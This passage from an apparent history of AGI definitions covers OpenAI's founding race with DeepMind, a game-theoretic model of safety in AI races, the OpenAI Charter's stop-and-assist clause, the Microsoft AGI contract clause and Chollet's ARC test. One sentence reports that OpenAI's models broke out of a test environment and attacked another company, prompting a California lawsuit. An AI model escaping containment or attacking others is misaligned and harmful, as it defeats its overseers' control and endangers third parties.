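OpenAI's founding also changed the race to build AGI. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wanted "something significant" within six to nine months, to show the field that OpenAI was serious. Some LessWrong readers of the emails concluded that the founders had sped up what they feared. One argued that a person can accept that AI will come without hastening it.

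The second premise has a reasonable basis. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever argued that powerful systems are hard to change after deployment, as attempts to add security to the internet have shown, so people should deal with AGI's risks before it exists. OpenAI also claimed on its early mission page that being at the forefront would let it influence the conditions under which AGI was created.

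The first builder's influence depends on how long its lead lasts. In a hard takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive. In a slower takeoff, rivals could catch up. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that others could copy a published advance almost immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers.

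OpenAI's public case for distributing AI is hard to reconcile with this premise. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a magazine suggesting that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any bad actor in check. No single developer could then impose its wishes on the rest, so it would matter less who came first. But this check would fail if the first developer could pull far ahead, because no others would be its equal. A laboratory could still prepare for both possibilities.

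The third premise is the weakest, because every competitor can believe it. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Yet DeepMind's founders had reportedly asked for an ethics board, and both laboratories soon published safety research agendas. Everitt and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2016 agenda and DeepMind's 2017 agenda as turning lofty worries about AGI into concrete problems in machine learning. Both covered harmful side effects and systems that exploit flaws in their rewards. The agendas don't show that either laboratory was more careful than the other.

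OpenAI's founders didn't fully trust one another either. In September 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Even if a more careful group builds AGI first, its members still have to decide which of them will control it.

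Trying to lead can also distract a well-intentioned laboratory from safety. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Each item would help OpenAI stay ahead, but none is a safety measure. He may have taken the safety work for granted, since OpenAI was doing some. But the list shows how a laboratory that accepts the argument for getting there first can come to treat leading as the main part of being safe.

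### A model of the race

The argument also requires that a careful developer can stay careful while others try to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who worked at or with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this assumption with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

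- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). All values in that range are equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect.
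- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

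The last condition, public information, is the easiest to follow with two teams. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, so A leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety level s, B can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2. B's AI would then work with a probability of about s − 0.2, and that is also B's expected payoff. If B lets A win instead, it expects half of A's chance of success, or 0.5s. The two options are equally good for B when

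s − 0.2 = 0.5s, which gives s = 0.4.

So A can take precautions up to a level of 0.4 without tempting B to overtake. If A chose 0.5, B could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.25 it expects from losing. At 0.4, B would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it already expects 0.2 from losing. A wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster. For any lead Δ (delta) and any enmity e, the same steps give s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken.

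| Lead | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.2 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

This result partly supports the argument for being first, since a leader with a long lead can be careful. But although Team A would prefer total safety, how much it gets depends on the size of its lead and how much Team B dislikes losing. If a third laboratory joins the race just behind the leader, the risk rises even if the newcomer loses.

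When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/μ. It also expects to lose ε/n, because it may win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that safety level, or total safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

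When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6.

The average risks below come from the formulas in the paper, with enmity at 0.5.

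| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With public information, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams alone, so the leader has less room for precautions. But when information is private and skill matters a great deal, the danger falls slightly, from 5% with two teams to 4% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

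Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. Ignorance is always the safest condition in their model, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Private information is riskier than public information when μ is 1, because weak winners are common, but public information is riskier when μ is 4, because a strong leader will still cut corners if a strong rival is close behind. The paper compares AI research at the time to the condition of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Published test scores presumably reduce that ignorance.

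The paper suggests several ways to reduce the risk. Teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and funders could favour technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Secrecy might help in some conditions, but it makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement between the teams would depend on.

### Replies to the model

The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, and nobody has measured μ or e for a real laboratory. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that developers need some safety just to make a system work in the real world. For example, a self-driving car that keeps crashing is a bad product. Developers would take those precautions anyway, so the model applies only to additional ones. Another suggestion was to add a government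 regulator. If it could enforce a minimum safety level for every team, no team could gain by going below it.

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with a race over many rounds. In each round, teams that follow safety procedures bear an extra cost and advance one step, while teams that ignore them avoid the cost and move faster. For example, an unsafe team moving one and a half times as fast finishes a 30-step race in 20 rounds. In this model, the risk falls only on the team that cut corners. This fits the case of a company that loses customers because its product is faulty, and it gives careful teams a chance to win after a reckless rival has failed. It poorly describes the case that worried OpenAI's founders, in which one developer's mistake harms everyone.

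The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in the original model, before the team knows whether it will win. With two teams, public information, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, each team's expected payoff is about 0.44. If both could commit to total safety, it would be 0.75. The paper proposes a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. A rival's victory is easier to accept when the winner has to share the gains, which would mean lower enmity in the model.

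Both teams would gain from an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI, treated this as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the benefits of success and the harm from failure, and have little to gain by cheating and little to lose if others cheat. Several of these conditions can change, whereas the original model treats the enmity between teams as fixed. Outside inspection, for example, can make cheating easier to detect.

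Talk of a race can do damage even when the race is not close. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Such rhetoric can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, and so help to bring about the race it describes. The formula for public information illustrates the effect on safety, although it assumes that teams know the true lead. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. Musk advised his colleagues in February 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", but in this model overestimating them makes a leader more dangerous.

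More recent critics apply these objections to governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would increase the risk of nuclear instability and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. It also points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one determines the outcome.

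A supporter of racing can reply that cooperation needs willing partners, and that a careful laboratory that drops out leaves the field to careless ones. The model partly supports this reply, since only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. But the model favours staying ahead only if the laboratory's presence doesn't narrow the leader's margin or increase hostility between teams, and OpenAI had already set off a bidding war for researchers in its first weeks.

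Brockman tried to pursue both aims. In January 2018 he sent Musk a plan to expand OpenAI to about 900 people by the end of 2020, and claimed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In the same email he called for more work on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Three months later OpenAI publicly promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

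## 2018 to April 2026: the OpenAI Charter and the contract that depended on AGI

The promise to stop competing comes from the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018 and still had on its website in August 2026. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found no change in the text since at least March 2019.

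In the Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do so. It then makes commitments under four headings:

- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI would use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and would avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly. It calls humanity the object of its "primary fiduciary duty", a legal term for the duty to put someone else's interests first. It expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.
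- Long-term safety: OpenAI would do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt it. The stop-and-assist clause, as people now call the promise to help a rival, comes under this heading.
- Technical leadership: OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
- Cooperative orientation: OpenAI would work with other institutions. It was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, as Sutskever had predicted privately two years earlier.

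The third commitment is the founders' argument for leading, now made in public. The stop-and-assist clause sets a limit on it.

### The wording of the definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that drafts contracts only while a lawyer directs it and checks every clause. The Charter gives no measure of "highly", such as how long a system must work alone or which decisions a person may still approve. OpenAI has not always included this condition when describing AGI. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead, which could describe a welding robot that decides almost nothing. They probably didn't mean to weaken the requirement, since they went on to imagine a computer working with minimal human input. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*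 described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that only gives advice could meet that description without being highly autonomous, as the Charter requires.

The definition uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs could qualify if together they did enough of the work, as with Nilsson's employment test. The definition also doesn't require learning.

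The Charter's "outperform" is stricter than the common definition's "at least as well as", because matching humans is not enough. But the Charter does not specify which humans to compare against or how to measure performance. If a program translates as well as a professional at a hundredth of the price, an employer would probably say it outperforms the professional, while a literary critic would call them equal. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. Unlike the Charter's definition, that version includes ties and excludes physical work.

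"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to tasks, hours or wages. The 100-task system described earlier covers 80% of tasks but only 55% of wages, so it passes on both measures. Whichever measure is used, a system could meet the definition and still never do some kinds of work, including all physical work if enough of the economy's work happened at desks.

On the usual reading, "economically valuable work" includes only work that people pay for, so a nanny's day with a child counts but a parent's identical day does not. This is a reasonable way to predict which payrolls will shrink, though a strange way to divide up human ability.

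### Why value is an unstable measure

If "most" means most of the value, whether AGI exists depends on prices, which AI changes. Suppose all the paid work in an economy is worth 100 units a year, and AI systems outperform humans at work worth 60 of them, so AGI exists by this measure. Competition between developers then cuts the price of the automated work by 80%, while people buy the same amount of it. That work is now worth 12 units and the rest is still worth 40, so the systems' share falls to 12 of 52, or 23%. The systems no longer meet the definition, although none has become less capable.

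People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which softens the effect.

| Amount of automated work bought, compared with before | Its value after the price cut | Total value of all work | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| Twice as much | 24 | 64 | 38% |
| Four times as much | 48 | 88 | 55% |
| Five times as much | 60 | 100 | 60% |

To stay above half, the systems would need to sell more than 3.3 times as much work as before. The price of human work matters too. If displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs and halve the pay there, the 12 units become 12 of 32, or 38%. A monopolist that kept its prices high could therefore meet the definition of AGI more easily than a company that made the same system cheap for everyone. That fits poorly with a mission to spread the benefits.

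Economists usually handle this sort of problem by valuing everything at the prices of one chosen year. At the prices before the cut, the systems still do 60% of the work. But somebody has to choose the year, and work that didn't exist then has no price for that year. Counting the hours people would need to do the same work avoids prices, but it gives an hour of surgery the same weight as an hour of filing. The Charter doesn't specify either method.

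Despite these problems with measuring a share of value, the economic approach has advantages. It needs no theory of intelligence. Employers and customers already judge work with their own money at stake, and governments already collect figures on jobs and wages. A developer can train a model on the questions in a published test, but would find it harder to fool paying customers for years.

The definition also concerns the effects of AGI that matter to people who don't study AI, such as lost incomes and concentrated power. These depend on what machines can do in place of people, and only indirectly on test scores. Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", since companies already surpass what any individual can do. People generally judge a company by what it produces, but Brockman and Sutskever didn't assume that output was always good. One of the dangers they listed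 was an out-of-control economy that grows without improving human lives.

Market evidence also lags behind what AI systems can do. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a new system, and the law may require a human signature in the meantime. The Charter's test is whether systems outperform people, so testers can compare the two on samples of paid work before anyone is replaced. These comparisons are much more useful than later wage statistics to anyone who wants to take precautions before AGI arrives.

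### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI said it included the stop-and-assist clause because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

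Such a promise could help because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can choose total safety if its follower doesn't mind losing. But the leader will slow down only if it believes the promise and expects to qualify for it, and the clause gives it little basis for judging either.

"Value-aligned" most naturally means that the other project shares the Charter's values, such as broad benefit and avoiding undue concentration of power. A careful government laboratory might not qualify if it intended to keep the benefits for one country. A commercial motive can hardly disqualify a rival, since OpenAI also has investors.

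Whether a project is "safety-conscious" depends partly on attitudes, but a laboratory can worry sincerely about safety and still do the work badly, so an outsider would need to inspect the work. Late in 2026 an interviewer asked Altman about the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he replied, "I don't know," and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. If OpenAI's chief executive cannot tell whether Anthropic is safe, OpenAI cannot tell whether its promise applies to Anthropic.

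The Charter doesn't say who decides when OpenAI must stop competing with another project and start assisting it. By default OpenAI decides, although it has the most to lose from stopping and, like any competitor, may sincerely believe that it is the most careful.

Whether a project counts as close depends partly on what "success" means. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and an 80% chance that its AGI would be safe if it did. The rival meets the trigger if success means building AGI, but not if it means building safe AGI, because the chance of that is only 48%. The trigger is harder still to reach if success means finishing first. If two equally strong laboratories each have an independent 60% chance of building AGI, there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, but each has only a 42% chance of being first. A close race, which the clause was supposed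 to prevent, could therefore end without either laboratory ever meeting the condition.

The forecast also requires information that rivals keep secret, such as unreleased results and plans for the next training run. Public predictions are a poor substitute. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes Altman as saying that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which runs from January 2025 to January 2029. If "probably" meant an even chance spread steadily over the four years, the chance of AGI in the first two would be about 29%, well below the clause's threshold. Altman was also predicting AGI from any developer, including OpenAI, whereas the clause concerns a rival that is ahead.

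"Stop competing" might mean that OpenAI stops training new models, or that it also withdraws its products from sale. "Assisting" might mean lending safety researchers, or handing over computing power and the models themselves. Competition authorities would also take an interest, since they generally object when large companies agree that one of them will leave a market. In September 2026 Altman wrote that laboratories need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public about safety (Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He meant measures such as independent auditors, which are much milder than ceasing to compete.

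### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has given no public sign of ever applying the clause to a rival. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reported on sworn testimony about merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic. A merger would end the competition between the two laboratories, but companies can discuss merging for many reasons unrelated to the Charter.

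The most direct public question came in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to stop-and-assist and to describe what it had done to prepare. The group did not ask OpenAI to stand aside for a particular project. It wanted the answer in the first annual report on OpenAI's mission, due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by December 2026. More than a year before the question, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) had assured California's attorney general that the organisation remained committed to its founding principles.

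The stop-and-assist clause may now have more legal weight than it had in 2018. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the restructured company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In an earlier comparison of the old and new structures, Not For Private Gain listed the clause as surviving with the rest of the Charter.

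In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) set out a second set of principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the stop-and-assist promise or say that the new list replaced the Charter. In the passage closest to that promise, he predicted periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could involve a pause, but everyone might resume afterwards, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by saying that the five principles guided its work.

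Later statements move further from the stop-and-assist clause. In September, Altman wrote that by "pacing" AI development he did not mean "stopping", and that no single laboratory should accumulate outsized power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That view is a reason to dislike stop-and-assist, which would remove a competitor and strengthen the leader. The worry is legitimate, but the 2018 Charter both makes the promise and warns about concentrated power, so OpenAI once thought the two compatible. By December 2026 OpenAI had supplemented the Charter without withdrawing it, and it was unclear which document would prevail if they conflicted.

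### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI also used the term AGI in a contract to determine who could sell which technologies. On 22 July 2019 it announced an investment from Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison traces the later versions of the arrangement, which changed most in its last seven months.

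| Date | Who decided that AGI existed | Test | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | None published, apart from the Charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI | Reportedly, the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not published | Revenue payments, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
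| February 2026 | The same | "Unchanged", but still not published | The same |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | None | No payments; Microsoft's licence for models and products runs to 2032 regardless |

The 2019 limit suited OpenAI's mission because Microsoft could make money from the technology developed before AGI but would have no commercial rights to AGI itself. But OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain by deciding early. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion over the following years, and Fortune mentions reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

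A profit threshold seemed to offer some protection. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to another requirement, that a system outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The work requirement matters because, if profit were enough by itself, a company could reach AGI with a single very popular product rather than a system with a broad range of abilities.

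The threshold makes sense as a term in an investment contract, though it is absurd as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped the returns of its early investors. Once its technology could earn enough to pay them in full, OpenAI could keep what came next for its mission. The financial columnist Matt Levine imagined this outcome in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes. OpenAI would hand its investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to benefiting humanity.

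Profit is even less stable than the value of work, because it also depends on costs and competitors. Suppose OpenAI's systems could bring in $200 billion over several years at a cost of $90 billion. The profit of $110 billion would meet the threshold. If a competitor then forced prices down by a quarter, revenue would fall to $150 billion and profit to $60 billion, and the same systems would no longer meet it. The reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast sales as well as judge the technology. The threshold also looked distant, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The Decoder adds that Microsoft would reportedly have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The two companies were reportedly already considering dropping the clause.

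### From a panel to a date

In September 2025 Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025), and the binding agreement followed on 28 October. Under it, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft would also keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to hosting its programming interface until AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

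Other rights no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI itself, alone or with others. If OpenAI withdrew in favour of a careful rival under the stop-and-assist clause, Microsoft could therefore go on developing AGI with OpenAI's technology, within limits on computing power that applied until someone declared AGI.

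Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* describes the power to declare AGI as passing from OpenAI's board to a panel that both companies would set up. OpenAI's own summary gives the panel a narrower role. It could reject a declaration, but the announced terms gave it no way to start the process if OpenAI chose not to make one.

The panel also needed a test for AGI, but the companies published neither the criteria nor the experts' names, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Independence would have protected the panel from pressure, but its members would still have had to decide whether to count tasks or wages, and whether physical work mattered. Honest experts could have disagreed about the same evidence, much as Aguilera Briones reached different verdicts under different definitions. Altman had called AGI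 "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement, The Decoder noted.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their arrangement still held. They said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition, so investors could not tell from it whether the reported $100 billion threshold had survived the October agreement.

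Two months later the companies removed the main reason AGI mattered to their contract. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a share of revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

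The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied. That is the sensible reading for payments and the licence. But the announcement also doesn't mention confidential research methods, and in October Microsoft's access to those still depended partly on the panel. Since the contract is private, outsiders can't rule out that a verification before 2030 would still have some effect.

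### What the contract did with a vague word

Contracts often use vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" and "material breach", and courts can usually apply them because judges have decided many similar cases. Courts had no such decisions to draw on for AGI. The people who knew most about the systems worked for one of the parties, and AGI had several respectable definitions that would have given different answers about whether it had been achieved.

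Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make the term "AGI" usable in their contract, first by tying it to a profit figure and then by appointing a panel to decide when it had been reached. The figure would have been easier to check than "outperform humans", but it measured profit rather than capability. The panel could have considered capability directly, but its members would have faced the same disagreement about what AGI means. In the end the companies chose a calendar date and a cap, which anyone can apply but which are unrelated to AGI.

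A hypothetical example shows why both companies might accept that exchange. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $2 billion a year for five years, but the payments stop after two years if a panel verifies AGI, which has a 40% chance. Microsoft can expect 60% of $10 billion plus 40% of $4 billion, or $7.6 billion. A fixed total of about $7.6 billion is worth the same on average and avoids a $6 billion dispute in which each company would have a strong interest in a particular definition of intelligence.

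Public authorities can sometimes avoid the term too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. The state alleged a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court can decide whether OpenAI endangered the public without deciding whether its models were AGI.

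The stop-and-assist clause cannot avoid the term "AGI" so easily, because it is meant to change OpenAI's behaviour shortly before AGI exists. OpenAI could still borrow from the contract by naming an outside body to judge whether a rival qualifies, publishing the tasks and human baseline that define success, and setting dates for reviewing the forecast. Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake and its own lawyers negotiating for it, obtained a panel and then a fixed date. The public, which the clause is meant to protect, took no part in drafting it and would have to rely on the two attorneys general to press for anything similar.

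## 2019 to 2024: defining AGI by learning or by levels, and the first claims that it exists

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its makers may have supplied the skill themselves. In 2023 other researchers claimed that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, mostly because the new chatbots could do so many different things. A group at Google DeepMind responded that year with a scale that grades both the range and the quality of a system's abilities.

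### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes two ways to "buy" skill. Engineers can build their own knowledge of a task into a program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess program Deep Blue, or they can give a learning program a huge amount of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The program could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

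In the extreme case, a program could store a huge number of situations from a game, each with a good response, and treat any new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it would master any video game and still be useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter accepted an agent that looks up its answers in a table, provided it succeeds, but Chollet does not. He argues that a human chess champion must have used a general ability to learn the game, but a machine may have acquired the skill in some other way.

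He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking three things into account:

- Priors are what the system already knows about a task before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to the count for a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but does for a slow learner that still needs it.
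- Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Legg and Hutter gave simplicity a central place in their measure, but Chollet's example shows that the simplest rule that fits past data can generalise poorly to new data.

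In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × G / (P + E)

Value is how much the task matters to whoever is measuring, G is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. Chollet expresses the last three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. P is the fraction accounted for by the system's starting knowledge, and E adds up what experience contributes. G is the fraction that the starting knowledge and the simplest training solution leave unexplained. One sentence in the paper calls G the fraction explained, but the formula gives the fraction unexplained. The full measure averages over all the tasks in the chosen range and gives less credit to a system that learns a task only some of the time.

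In an example with invented numbers, three systems reach the same skill at a task. Value and skill are both set at 1, and G is what remains after accounting for priors and experience.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Heavily trained | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Programmed by hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

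An ordinary test would rank all three equally, and an employer might too, since the hand-built program does the job as well as the quick learner. Chollet's measure addresses the "learn" part of the definition of AGI much more than the "perform" part.

Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's formula, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this and rejects the idea of an absolute scale, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest route. He proposes to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans, and offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024),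 a commentary in the form of questions and answers, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### The first ARC test

Since the formula is impractical, Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. The test controls priors and experience without calculating them. Each task consists of a few pairs of grids, usually about three, with squares in up to ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and must construct the second, including its height and width. In the 2019 version, the solver had three attempts and got no credit for an answer that was nearly right.

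In one task, a red shape and a blue shape start apart, and in the finished grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver has to work out this rule without being told it, which requires treating patches of colour as objects and recognising that contact ends the movement.

The tasks assume only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which humans are born with according to one theory in developmental psychology. They use no words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet made 400 tasks for practice and 600 for evaluation, and kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one should not help with another. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without training.

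The test covers only part of his definition. His definition concerns how efficiently a system learns to solve tasks, but an ARC score records only how many it solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC also doesn't require a skill to last, so a system could solve every task and remember nothing the next day. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what high scores on the test show, points out that the learning happens inside a single task, when the solver infers a rule from the examples.

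### What o3 scored, and what it cost

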